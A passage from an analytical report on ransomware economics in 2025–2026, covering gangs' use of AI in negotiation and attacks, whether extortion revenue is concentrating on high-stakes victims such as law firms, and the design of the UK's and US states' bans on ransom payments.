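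Those estimates may have been worthless. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid, and an AI model without records of earlier negotiations has little to base a probability on. A gang that kept such records could make better estimates, but there is no public evidence that any gang has used AI to learn from them.

AI hasn't saved gangs much money in setting ransom demands, because this was never expensive. GuidePoint says that negotiators commonly look up a victim on business databases such as Crunchbase or ZoomInfo. The revenue figures they find are often a poor guide to what the victim will pay, since revenue explained little of the difference between ransoms in the Dutch police data. AI lets gangs base the demand on the contents of the victim's files instead. FulcrumSec used such an analysis to justify its price and avoid lowering it.

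### Negotiation

DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) describes messages from established ransomware groups as more polished and better judged psychologically, apparently because of language models. Inexperienced groups remained erratic, and some lost leverage by setting impossible deadlines or publishing data too early.

A gang can also use a model to imitate expertise it lacks. DragonForce told victims that it had lawyers on staff who understood the victims' legal exposure. GuidePoint considers this almost certainly false and thinks the "lawyer" is a language model. Even wrong legal advice can frighten a company that isn't consulting its own lawyer, though it should work less well on a law firm.

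Claims about more elaborate systems are mostly guesses. Check Point's *Ransomware in Q2 2025* (2025) reported that a service called Global Group offered AI-supported negotiation, but details such as bots that build psychological profiles of decision-makers reflect what experts believed the tools could do.

Negotiation could become one of the tasks where AI saves gangs the most labor, since talks with Dutch victims lasted 111 hours on average and skilled negotiators are scarce. But no published figures show that AI has shortened these talks or made more victims pay. Among Coveware's clients, the payment rate for data theft fell to 15% in mid-2026, while gangs were adopting AI tools. The gang with the largest reported takings, the Silent Ransom Group, relied on phone calls and prepared scripts.

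### Cheap attacks without leverage

In September 2026, SOCRadar found an open server belonging to an operator of the ransomware group n0n. *AI Wrote This Ransomware Crew's Tools. Stolen Passwords Got It In* (Hinton, 2026) describes 829 attack scripts and an AI coding agent that could use 154 models. The agent wrote and repaired much of the code while a person directed the operation. By 22 October, the AI bill had passed $7,216, most of it for models without safety limits.

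The server's files tied the operator to at least 23 organisations, or roughly $314 in AI fees for each. At that rate, a gang demanding $100,000 would recover its AI costs if one victim in 318 paid. The fees exclude the operator's time and other expenses, but they show that AI assistance adds little to the cost of an attack.

By 19 October, n0n's leak site listed 93 victims and demands totalling $283.7 million. SOCRadar checked 55 of the group's bitcoin addresses and found no payments, and Hinton found none when he checked them again on 28 October. The site marks five anonymous entries as settled, but one seems to be an internal test. The group gives each victim a separate address and SOCRadar didn't have all of them, so some victims may have paid. Still, the evidence suggests n0n collected little or nothing.

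One listing of 38 maritime and logistics companies accounted for $275.8 million, or 97%, of the total. At least 21 of them may have used the same software provider, so n0n may have obtained their data through a single supplier, much as CL0P did in its mass thefts. None of the 38 was marked as having settled by the deadline, and n0n published them all. Any group can demand a large sum, so the total is better evidence of how much n0n wanted than of how much it could make victims pay.

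The group also made it hard to pay. It first charged victims 10% of the ransom to open negotiations, before they could see what it had stolen, and later stopped negotiating altogether. Bad bargaining is as plausible an explanation as weak leverage for why the group failed despite its good attack tools. In some attacks n0n did have leverage, because it claimed to hold the only remaining copy of data it had deleted.

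*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes two other hackers who struggled to make money from their attacks. One used AI to breach nine Mexican government agencies, and the other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies. A program called JADEPUFFER ran an entire ransomware attack with a language model but kept no decryption keys, so paying couldn't have recovered anything. Its ransom note also gave a sample bitcoin address copied from technical documentation.

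Investigators linked an affiliate of the Aurora gang to more than 20 targets between April and July 2026, with two confirmed ransom payments and two probable ones, according to *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations*, another Cyber Security News article. The records show the affiliate planning attacks with an AI assistant only in the final weeks, so AI may have contributed little to those payments.

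### Which costs have fallen most

The cost of reading stolen data has probably fallen by the largest factor. Gangs used to skim a few folders and threaten to publish the rest unread, because reading everything would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Carrying out an attack also takes much less labour, and the evidence for this is stronger because it comes from many more cases. Research before an attack is cheaper too, but it never cost much. Setting a demand already cost almost nothing, and any savings in negotiation have not been measured.

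The evidence therefore supports only half of Premise 4. AI has made it easier to set a ransom for high-stakes victims once a gang has their files, but there is little evidence that it has made these victims easier to find beforehand. When attacking organisations and reading stolen files both take little effort, gangs have more reason to break into many organisations and look for the valuable ones afterwards. This would raise high-stakes victims' share of ransom revenue without necessarily raising their share of attacks.

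Uren sees two strategies for responding to falling payment rates. The INC and Lynx gangs use AI to attack more often, while FulcrumSec uses it to get more from each victim. Neither strategy requires choosing victims in advance. No published account of these exposed servers describes a list of organisations ranked by how badly a leak would hurt them. Such a list would make the case for AI-assisted selection much stronger.

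## Whether extortion as a whole is concentrating

Concentration can mean that high-stakes victims account for a rising share of attacks or a rising share of ransom money. One share can rise while the other falls.

Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations in a year, 100 of them high-stakes. Twenty of the 100 pay $500,000 each, and 270 of the other 900 pay $100,000 each. High-stakes victims account for 10% of attacks and 27% of the ransom money. The next year they attack 2,000 organisations, 120 of them high-stakes. Twenty-four of the 120 pay $2 million each, and 188 of the other 1,880 pay $100,000 each. High-stakes victims then account for 6% of attacks but 72% of the ransom money.

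An analyst has to decide which victims count as high-stakes before looking at the payments. Otherwise anyone who pays a lot will be counted as high-stakes, and revenue will look concentrated in that group every year. Nobody records what each victim stood to lose, so the best available substitute is the victim's industry, which is a crude measure.

### More victims and more gangs

Three companies that monitor leak sites recorded their highest quarterly totals in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point counted 2,830 victims and GuidePoint counted 2,760. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Comparitech counted 2,627.

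The trackers evidently don't follow exactly the same gangs, since Check Point found 117 active groups and GuidePoint 112. They may also date cases differently. Pogorelec reports that a group called DeadLock listed most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from older attacks. A tracker that counts by listing date would put them all in the third quarter.

One break-in can also produce several listings. MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data after an attack in June, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients as victims.

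These differences are small compared with the growth. GuidePoint's count rose 75% in a year and Comparitech's 61%. Insurance Journal reports that the insurer Cowbell, whose data doesn't depend on what gangs post, also saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025, though it may have had more customers. The rise may be recent, because Hinton reports that the security company Zscaler counted 3% fewer victims in the year to March 2026 than in the year before.

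Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted, or 9%. The rest may still be real, since many victims prefer to say nothing. Public bodies find it harder to stay silent. In the first quarter, Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) listed 35 of 97 attacks on government as confirmed, or 36%. A study of confirmed attacks alone would therefore overrepresent public bodies relative to private victims such as law firms.

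Leak sites have a similar bias, because gangs often remove victims who pay. Suppose gangs attack 100 law firms and 900 other organisations, and 40% of the law firms and 10% of the others pay. The sites then list 60 law firms among 870 victims, so law firms seem to make up about 7% of victims rather than 10%. If more law firms began to pay, their share of the listings would fall even if gangs attacked as many as before.

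With that caution, the industries listed on leak sites give some support to the idea that extortion is concentrating. By Comparitech's count, attacks on finance rose 72% in the third quarter and attacks on technology rose 70%, compared with 27% for all victims. Hinton reports that a sustained campaign against private equity firms, which manage other people's money, helped return banking and finance to GuidePoint's ten most attacked industries. But manufacturing was still the most attacked industry, and one quarter is a short period.

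### Larger victims, but not more keepers of secrets

Coveware's cases include victims who paid, which avoids the main bias of leak sites. But the cases are few, and Veeam warns that they aren't a representative sample of the market.

| Coveware's cases | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median number of employees | 200 | 500 | 750 |
| 11 to 10,000 employees | 85.5% | 81% | 75.8% |
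| More than 10,000 employees | About 10% | 14% | 19.2% |
| Professional services | 18.9% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| Healthcare | 15.3% | 17.6% | 14.1% |
| Financial services | 6.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Software services | 7.2% | Not in the top five | 17.2% |

The median victim had 362 employees in the third quarter of 2025 and roughly twice as many in the second quarter of 2026. The growth looks steeper in the table because the table starts from an unusually low quarter. The share of victims with more than 10,000 employees also nearly doubled, but the percentages imply only about 11 such cases out of 111 in late 2025 and 19 out of 99 in mid-2026. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20.

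Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributes the larger median mainly to data thieves who target big companies, and says the median falls when opportunistic ransomware services lead the market. Coveware's recent rankings don't fit this well. The leading groups that rely on encryption had 27% of cases in late 2025, when the median was 200, and 41% in the next quarter, when it was 500.

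In any case, size is the wrong measure for conclusion 5. Professional services, healthcare and financial services are the industries that most clearly hold secrets or money in trust, and together they made up 41% of Coveware's cases in the fourth quarter of 2025, 39% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36% in the second. Over that period, the median victim almost quadrupled in size and the Silent Ransom Group was running its campaign against law firms. The decline could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a rise.

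Counting software companies as high-stakes too changes the result, with the share rising from 48% in late 2025 to 54% in mid-2026. They could reasonably be included, because Coveware says they give extortionists leverage through customer data, stolen credentials and disruption to the companies that depend on them. But an extortionist may target a software company mainly to get into its customers' systems, not because it has duties like a law firm's.

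In October 2025, Coveware proposed a change in the mix of industries as a test. So far, the result is positive for software and negative for professional services.

### How much of the money comes from a few victims

Revenue is much more concentrated than attacks. In the second quarter of 2026, half of Coveware's paying clients paid $150,000 or less, while the average payment was $1.88 million. The other half, nine or ten of about 19 organisations, therefore paid at least 96% of the money.

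The same calculation gives the upper half a share of at least 81% in the third quarter of 2025, at least 73%, 78% and 96% in the next three quarters, and at least 80% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures look more like one extraordinary quarter than a steady rise, though they are minimums and the true shares could have moved differently. Dutch police records also show heavy concentration from 2019 to 2022, so it isn't new.

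What changed by mid-2026 was that several of the largest payments among Coveware's clients bought silence instead of a decryption key.

For extortion as a whole, the share supplied by law firms is very uncertain. Chainalysis's estimates for 2025 work out at about $430 million per half-year. There is no comparable figure for 2026, so suppose that other extortion continued at the same pace:

- The $10 million payment that Chainalysis traced would be about 2% of the half-year's revenue.
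- The three payments reported in the press, at least $46 million together, would be about 10%.
- The $207 million in the gang's leaked records would be about a third. If total revenue stayed flat and already included this money, it would be almost half.

The law firms' share of ransom payments seems most likely to be between a tenth and a third, since the press reports almost certainly miss some payments and the leaked records may overstate them. Chainalysis also misses payments by other victims, which would make the true share smaller.

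Even a tenth is a large share for so few victims. The 27 firms that supposedly paid and all 197 posts on the gang's leak site add up to about 4% of the roughly 5,000 victims that GuidePoint counted in the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of those posts are older or concern other industries, so law firms attacked by this gang probably make up an even smaller share of victims.

Other data thieves have had mixed results. GuidePoint found that payments traced to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. CL0P named about 71 victims after stealing mainly engineering files through Windchill, a product-design program, but GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. GuidePoint thinks stolen customer data puts victims under more regulatory pressure than stolen engineering files do. The difference fits the idea that extortionists earn more from other people's secrets than from a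 company's own, although the $600,000 average leaves out victims who refused to pay.

### The case for a shift to smaller victims

Corsin Carmichael, founder of the monitoring service eCrime.ch, sees gangs turning to small and medium-sized companies because "smaller victims pay faster" (quoted in Computing). He adds that payments are falling despite record claims, so gangs seem to be doing more work for less money. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) likewise reported that attacks on smaller businesses had reached a new high, though that could happen in a record year without their share of attacks rising.

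The Chainalysis report containing Carmichael's remarks also includes the opposite view. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the company linked the higher median payment to gangs focusing on larger victims. The median would also rise if small victims stopped paying, so the increase doesn't show which view is right.

Coveware's interpretation is closer to Carmichael's. The company says the victims in its mid-2026 cases point more to "scale, repeatability, and leverage" than to hunting big companies. It said affiliates of ransomware services got their best returns in the first quarter from smaller organisations, which cost little to attack and often pay a modest sum. But its parent company, Veeam, wrote that attackers in the same quarter often put more effort into selecting a victim than into attacking it. Neither company published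 evidence of how long gangs spend on selection, and the cases show only whom the gangs attacked.

Carmichael could still be right even though Coveware's median victim has grown larger. Coveware handled about 99 cases in a quarter when trackers counted more than 2,000 victims. A dentist's office that loses its files to a newcomer probably won't hire a professional negotiator, so attacks on small businesses could multiply without affecting Coveware's figures.

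### How the alternatives compare

| Possible response to falling payments | What it predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing high-stakes victims | A larger share of attacks on organisations that hold secrets in trust | Their share of Coveware's cases went from 41% to 36%, but finance grew fastest on leak sites in Q3 2026 |
| Quitting | Fewer gangs and victims | Check Point counted 117 gangs, up from 91 a quarter earlier, and a record number of victims |
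| Other crimes | Less extortion, more income from selling access or from fraud | Extortion grew; traced payments to access brokers stayed at about $14 million in 2025 |
| More encryption | More cases with locked or disrupted systems | Disruption appeared in 58% of Coveware's cases in Q1 2026 and 42% in Q2 |
| More and smaller victims | Higher counts and smaller typical victims | Counts rose, but Coveware's median victim grew |

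Quitting fits worst. Individual gangs certainly give up, but others more than replace them.

The evidence against a return to encryption is weaker, because Coveware warns that its disruption figure depends on which computer logs survive. The prediction also has some support, since gangs that rely on encryption were involved in a disproportionate share of the cases where victims paid in early 2026. Gangs that noticed this would have a reason to lock systems more often, even if most hadn't done so by the summer.

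Brokers' flat income is also consistent with rising sales volume. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. If brokers still earned the same in total, they must have sold far more access.

The evidence therefore supports the first half of the last prediction, more victims, better than any other prediction. It is still unclear whether the victims are also smaller. A few specialist gangs may be collecting very large sums from law firms while a growing number of others attack whatever they can reach. That would concentrate revenue while spreading attacks more widely, as in the example with 1,000 and 2,000 victims.

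### Payment rates, new gangs, AI and defences

Falling payment rates are a poor explanation for the surge of 2026. Coveware's rate changed little in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GuidePoint's victim count rose by three-quarters. The timing would be unexplained even if gangs were reacting late to the earlier decline.

If refusals were pushing gangs towards victims more likely to pay, local government would be an obvious target. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local government bodies with encrypted data paid, more than in any other sector. Comparitech's count of attacks on government rose 36% in the third quarter of 2026, somewhat faster than the 27% for all victims, but the government count had risen only 2% in the first quarter. This is at most weak evidence that gangs are shifting targets, and the shift would be towards victims who need their systems back.

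New gangs explain the surge better. The ten most active groups accounted for 71% of the victims Check Point counted in the first quarter of 2026 and 49% in the third. Multiplying these shares by Check Point's totals gives about 1,510 victims listed by the top ten in the first quarter and 1,390 in the third. The number listed by all other groups rose from about 620 to 1,440, which accounts for the entire increase.

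Forty-two of the groups active in the third quarter had never listed a victim before, though their members may not all be new to crime. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes how police action scatters affiliates, who then join the surviving gangs. Some of these affiliates could just as well start their own gangs, in which case police pressure would be the cause of those new groups.

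AI may have helped these newcomers. GuidePoint cites an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against servers running PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker broke into the first 11 within 26 seconds of starting the campaign. The victims all used PaperCut, and nothing suggests that they had unusually much to lose. GuidePoint expects AI to bring more attacks on organisations that were once too small or obscure to be worth a human attacker's time, which is the opposite of conclusion 5, at least for attacks.

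However, the timing only partly fits AI as an explanation. Check Point's monthly count peaked in August and fell by a fifth in September, when, according to Britain's NCSC, a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began. Victims often appear on leak sites weeks after the attack, so that rise may only show in the counts for late 2026. Attackers working alone or in very small groups, who should benefit most from AI, made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter but only 6% in the third.

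Small companies can be over-represented among victims even if gangs attack companies of all sizes equally, because small companies stop a smaller share of attacks. Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% at those with 3,001 to 5,000. Its survey can't show whether victims are getting smaller, because Sophos keeps the mix of company sizes the same every year.

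Defences may also explain why the victims among Coveware's clients became larger. Phishing and other impersonation became the most common way into its clients' systems in the second quarter of 2026, and Coveware considers large enterprises especially exposed to these methods. The increase in large victims would then reflect the method of attack rather than how much they had to lose.

### What data would settle the matter

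The most useful record would be a list of incidents that includes victims who paid and victims who never appeared on a leak site. For each incident, it would give the victim's industry and number of employees, the kind of data stolen, whether the gang locked any systems, the demand and the payment. Response firms, insurers and blockchain analysts each hold some of this information. If they matched their records confidentially, they could measure both kinds of concentration for the same victims.

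The list would have to be much longer than Coveware's to detect a small change. With about 100 cases a quarter, the share of victims in professional services, healthcare and finance would have to change by about 13 percentage points before anyone could rule out chance. With 1,000 cases, a change of four points would be enough.

It would also need to cover failed attacks and the number of organisations in each industry. If gangs phoned twice as many law firms but the firms' staff were half as likely to fall for the calls, the number of victims would stay the same despite the increased targeting.

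Researchers could isolate the effect of falling payments by comparing industries in which payment rates fell at different times. If refusals push gangs elsewhere, attacks should first decline in the industries that stopped paying early and then rise in those that still paid. If AI or new gangs are responsible, attacks should rise in both at about the same time.

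## What this implies for bans on ransom payments and their alternatives

Britain may soon provide part of that comparison, because it plans a partial ban, which prohibits some classes of victim from paying ransoms and leaves others free to pay. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would bar hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) presents the ban as a way to make these organisations less attractive targets.

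The argument for any ban has four premises: ransom payments keep attacks going, a ban reduces payments, attackers notice, and they then attack less. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the replies to these objections are more convincing for a hospital that needs its systems back than for a law firm that wants its files kept private.

### Ransoms as funding and as motive

The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) compared a partial ban on ransom payments with a complete ban and with several reporting duties. The Home Office expected lower payments to make it harder for gangs to build and sustain their operations, but attacks may now be too cheap for this to matter much. The n0n operator spent about $314 on AI for each organisation tied to it, which a gang can afford without first collecting a ransom.

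Ransoms matter more as a motive, for which the Home Office has a better example. After the police operation against LockBit, many of its affiliates earned nothing from attacks that had cost them a lot to prepare.

A ban would still leave gangs with some income, since they can sell stolen data or use it for fraud. Most stolen files are worth far less than a ransom, but a law firm's merger plans could be worth a lot to a dishonest share trader.

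### Payments made in secret

Victims might pay despite a ban and hide it. The Home Office expects most reputable cryptocurrency brokers to refuse illegal payments, but a desperate victim could still use a disreputable one.

A victim could also hire someone who secretly pays the ransom. In October 2026 Zohar Pinhasi, the owner of the Florida company MonsterCloud, appeared in court on wire fraud charges. According to the US Department of Justice's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026), he falsely claimed that he could decrypt files without paying criminals. Greig (2026), in *DOJ charges ransomware recovery CEO for secretly paying hackers*, reports that he allegedly charged clients $19 million and paid gangs about $8 million. In one 2023 case he allegedly paid an $8,200 ransom and billed the client $150,000. Pinhasi denied lying to clients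 when the news organisation ProPublica investigated him in 2019.

Prosecutors accuse Pinhasi of deceiving his clients, but under a ban some clients might prefer to be deceived. They could recover their files, pay a large bill for "proprietary tools" and never ask how the tools worked. The case also suggests that enforcement would be slow. ProPublica exposed MonsterCloud's secret payments in 2019, but the grand jury did not indict Pinhasi until September 2026 (Dudley, 2026, *Cybersecurity CEO Indicted for Allegedly Scamming Millions From Ransomware Victims*).

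Paying to keep stolen data from being published is easier to hide than paying for a decryption key. When a council's locked systems suddenly start working again, people will ask why, but if a firm's payment keeps its data from being published, outsiders see nothing.

A fine has to be very large to deter a payment that the authorities probably won't detect. Suppose a decryption key is worth $10 million to a power company and the gang wants $5 million. Paying leaves the company $5 million better off, so if it has a one in five chance of getting caught, only a fine above $25 million would deter it. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the British penalties will include fines, but the Cabinet Office's announcement gives no amounts. Penalties for the executives who approve a payment might work better, because a fine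 on the company puts only the company's money at risk.

If paying a ransom is illegal, the gang can also extort the victim again by threatening to tell the police about the first payment. The victim can't check whether the gang has destroyed the evidence. The leak of the Silent Ransom Group's chats showed that such records can come out even when a gang wants to keep them private.

This objection partly supports a ban, because a victim who foresees the second demand has more reason to refuse the first. But victims who pay anyway are worse off. The government could weaken the gang's threat by reducing the penalty for victims who confess, but too much leniency would make it attractive to pay and then confess.

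### Whether gangs would notice

Britain will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but, for security reasons, it won't publish a full list of those covered. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that a government spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. An expert whom The Record quoted earlier thought gangs were unlikely to study British law closely enough to take a partial ban into account. He warned that such a ban could make recovery harder without making attacks less likely.

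Gangs can recognise a hospital or a school without a list, though. They also take some account of British rules once they have broken in. The Home Office says they have considered the size of the data regulator's fines when making demands.

Gangs could also learn of a ban from refusals, but this might take a long time, especially if most victims already refused to pay. If 40% of British hospitals used to pay, six refusals in a row would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so a gang would soon suspect that something had changed. If only 10% used to pay, the gang would need to see 29 refusals in a row to be equally sure.

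A secret list could still work like LoJack, by lowering what gangs expect to earn from any British victim. But the ban covers few organisations. The Home Office estimates that there are about 12,500 public bodies and, very roughly, 26,700 infrastructure operators, which together make up around 1.5% of British organisations. Their share of attacks is probably higher, because they are larger than average and have more systems to attack.

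British victims are also a small part of the gangs' business. Zorz describes an early 2025 workshop at RUSI, a London defence think tank, where some of the 38 participants said British victims were probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If British victims supply 5% of a gang's income and the ban stops half of those payments, the gang loses 2.5% of its income. It would have little reason to quit, though it might avoid British hospitals if it could easily find other victims.

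### Victims who can't recover

Even if gangs eventually learn that a ban stops victims from paying, the Home Office expects them to keep attacking until they do. In the meantime, some victims will be unable to buy a decryption key they badly need. After the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology services for the National Health Service, two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures. A ban could prolong such disruption if the attackers offered a working key and the hospital had no other quick way to recover.

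The usual reply is that paying doesn't save victims much. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which costs averaged $5.06 million for victims who paid and $5.17 million for those who refused. These figures exclude the ransom, which would normally be much more than the $110,000 difference. But the victims who paid may have suffered worse attacks, in which case paying saved them more than this difference.

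Sophos found that 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover it in 2026, up from 54% a year earlier. A ban on ransom payments could hurt the remaining third most.

Concern about such victims led the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts convened by the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, to advise against an immediate ban. Its April 2024 roadmap set out 16 milestones for governments to reach before considering one, covering preparedness, deterrence, disruption of gangs and help for victims. Preparing first makes sense for encryption attacks, because a well-prepared victim can recover without the attackers' key. It helps less with data theft, because even perfect backups can't make stolen data secret again.

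### Gangs that test the ban

A government could protect patients by allowing exceptions to a payment ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say* reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised exemptions for national security. In the consultation, 43% of respondents wanted exceptions and 40% didn't, according to the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025).

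Exceptions to a ban give gangs a reason to test it by doing as much damage as possible. Suppose an attack on a hospital group costs $500,000 and has a one in 20 chance of frightening ministers into allowing a $20 million payment. The attack would bring in $1 million on average, twice what it cost. Governments faced the same commitment problem with kidnappers. A ban without exceptions would avoid it only if gangs believed that ministers would let patients suffer rather than change the law.

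Emergency help with recovery would make ministers' refusal to allow payment more believable, because they could help victims without letting them pay. The £90 million that accompanies the British plan is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban doesn't cover. The Budget separately allocated £154 million to the country's cyber defences.

Gangs that avoid hospitals may attack someone else instead. The Home Office considered this risk low because gangs are opportunistic, but gangs too opportunistic to switch victims wouldn't be deterred from attacking hospitals in particular either. The Home Office also argued, more convincingly, that moving attacks from critical services to less critical ones would still reduce the harm. That would be benign displacement, provided the new victims don't hold secrets whose release would ruin other people.

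Even a gang that breaks in wherever it can has to choose which victims its negotiators spend time on. A partial ban could therefore shift its effort towards victims who are still allowed to pay, even if it attacks the same organisations as before.

### The law in December 2026

The British ban isn't in force yet. The government intends to legislate through its National Security Bill and publish further details in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December. According to the BBC report cited by Zorz, the ban will also apply to extortion that involves only data theft. Medium and large organisations will have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and again after 28 days.

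Ministers have dropped the part of the earlier plan that would have affected law firms most. Under the 2025 proposals, a victim outside the ban would have had to tell the government that it intended to pay. Officials would have given advice, and could have blocked the payment only if it went to a sanctioned gang or broke terrorist-financing law. Under the current plan, victims will have to disclose a payment only after making it.

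Forty-seven per cent of respondents to the consultation supported the idea for everyone outside the ban and 44% opposed it. Support was much higher among individuals (64%) than organisations (36%). The idea would have slowed down victims who were about to pay in a panic. But Weil reportedly paid within three days of the demand, and a British firm that acted as fast might pay before its first report was due.

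Two American states already have partial bans. In 2021 North Carolina prohibited state agencies and local public bodies, including schools, from paying a ransom or communicating with the attacker. The statute describes an attacker who encrypts data and offers to decrypt it for money, so it may not cover a demand based only on stolen data. Florida's law, passed in 2022, covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, and applies to ransoms demanded to prevent publication of data.

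The US federal government has no general ban on ransom payments, but the Treasury can penalise anyone who pays a sanctioned gang, even if they didn't know who was behind the attack. The Treasury treats prompt reporting to the police as grounds for leniency. Britain also prohibits payments to sanctioned gangs, but Martin reports that its authorities didn't open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026.

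| Measure | Whom it binds | What it means for a private law firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British plan | Public bodies and infrastructure operators can't pay; medium and large organisations must report attacks | May pay, but must report if it is large enough |
| North Carolina and Florida bans | State and local public bodies | Nothing |
| US sanctions | Anyone subject to US jurisdiction | Can't pay a sanctioned gang |
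| US incident-reporting law of 2022 | Infrastructure operators, which must report a ransom within 24 hours of paying, under rules the law tells the government to write | Usually nothing |
| Australia's reporting duty, in force since May 2025 | Infrastructure operators and businesses with turnover above A$3 million, within 72 hours of paying | May pay, but must report the payment if it is large enough |
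| Counter Ransomware Initiative's 2023 pledge | Institutions under participating governments, voluntarily | Nothing |

The Counter Ransomware Initiative is an international group of governments. The Home Office says that 40 members and eight global insurance bodies supported its pledge, which isn't legally binding. None of the measures in the table would stop a law firm from paying an unsanctioned gang for silence.

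### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have published a rigorous evaluation of either state ban. Evaluating one would be difficult even with good records. If public bodies in a state suffered about ten attacks a year before a ban and seven a year afterwards, the drop could easily be due to chance.

Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid the ransom in 2026. This doesn't show whether bans work, because the survey covered 17 countries, few of whose local governments are subject to a ban, and Sophos doesn't break the figure down by state. It surveyed 1,214 organisations with encrypted data across all sectors and doesn't say how many were state or local governments. If about 80 were, the margin of error would be ten percentage points either way. The figure does suggest that a ban would affect many victims who now pay, and that many of them would need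 another way to recover.

The British government hasn't put a value on the benefits of its plan either. The Home Office estimated that a partial ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years, compared with £5.3 million for a complete ban and £18.3 million for reviewing payments in advance. On that estimate, the partial ban would more than pay for itself if it prevented one attack as costly as the 2020 attack on Redcar and Cleveland council, which cost £8.7 million. But the estimate leaves out the extra recovery costs of victims who are banned from paying, which are the main objection to the policy.

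The ban may also prevent fewer payments than it seems to. Government policy already stops public bodies from using central funds for ransoms, and when the Home Office estimated the cost of reporting payments, it assumed public bodies made none. If that is right, the ban would only reduce payments by the infrastructure operators.

The effects of a ban will be hard to evaluate without better records from before it. The Home Office admits that under-reporting leaves no true baseline for payments. The number of reported attacks also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to a ban. The British data regulator received 173 ransomware reports in the first quarter of 2023, 511 in the second and 211 in the third. A breach at a single supplier can cause such a jump, since each of its customers may file a report. If mandatory reporting began a year or two before the ban, researchers could compare the two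 periods and check whether attacks moved to organisations that are still allowed to pay.

### What a partial ban leaves out

In the worked example, after payment rates fall, the 50 high-stakes victims bring in $40 million and the 950 ordinary victims bring in $9.5 million. A ban that covered all the ordinary victims but none of the high-stakes ones would remove at most about 19% of the revenue.

The same ban would stop 95 of the 115 payments, cutting the payment rate from 11.5% to 2%. A minister could truthfully announce that fall even though gangs still collected more than four-fifths of the money.

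A partial ban could even help a gang find high-stakes victims, because the gang could rule out organisations that are barred from paying. If the gang in the example has enough people for only 100 attacks and can't recognise high-stakes victims, it hits about five of them and makes $2.95 million. If a public ban then covers 500 of the ordinary organisations, the gang skips those and chooses from the other 500, so it hits about ten high-stakes victims and makes $6.9 million.

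This is a good reason not to publish a list, but if gangs can't tell who is banned from paying, they will continue attacking hospitals and power companies.

The British ban is better targeted than the one in the example, because hospitals and power companies can be high-stakes victims. If it covered ten of the 50 high-stakes victims and 300 ordinary organisations, it would remove $11 million, or 22% of the revenue.

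Sophos's figures also support the choice of sectors, at least for encryption, because the ban covers many of the organisations most likely to pay for a decryption key. Among organisations whose data was encrypted, 54% of central government bodies, 53% of transport and distribution companies, 47% of energy companies and utilities and 45% of healthcare providers paid, compared with 42% in business and professional services.

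The ban does much less to stop payments for silence. Britain recognises 13 sectors of critical infrastructure, including finance but not legal services. The ban might therefore prevent a bank from paying to keep merger documents secret, but allow its law firm to pay for the same purpose. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted the ban to cover suppliers to public bodies and infrastructure operators, which could include some law firms. But a supplier rule would be hard to define, and it would miss a firm whose clients are all private companies.

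The reporting duty has a similar gap because it depends on an organisation's size, and even a small therapy clinic or specialist law firm can hold secrets that would ruin people if published.

### A ban on paying for silence alone

A government could instead prohibit all victims from paying to suppress stolen data, but still allow them to buy decryption keys. This would cover law firms without leaving a hospital unable to reopen its wards. Victims would give up less than under a full ban, because a promise to delete data is worth much less than a working key. If half of the $40 million from high-stakes victims in the example was paid to suppress data, such a ban would remove $20 million, or about 40% of all ransom revenue.

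Gangs could get around a ban on paying for data deletion by selling the deletion together with a decryption key. Under double extortion, a victim could say that it had paid only for the key and that the gang had deleted the data for free. A gang that only steals data might also start locking a few servers so that its victims could legally pay for a key. Locking the servers would cause more disruption than the data extortion the law was meant to prevent.

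The law could allow victims to buy a decryption key only if an independent response firm confirms that they can't restore their systems without it. This would have ruled out payments by the 13 Dutch victims who could restore everything from backups and still paid an average of €1.5 million. The check would delay some victims who urgently need a key, so it would have to take hours instead of weeks.

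A firm whose files reveal where a witness is hiding would have a strong claim to an exception from a ban on ransom payments, for the same reasons that a Colombian court rejected a ban on paying kidnappers.

### Telling the government and telling clients

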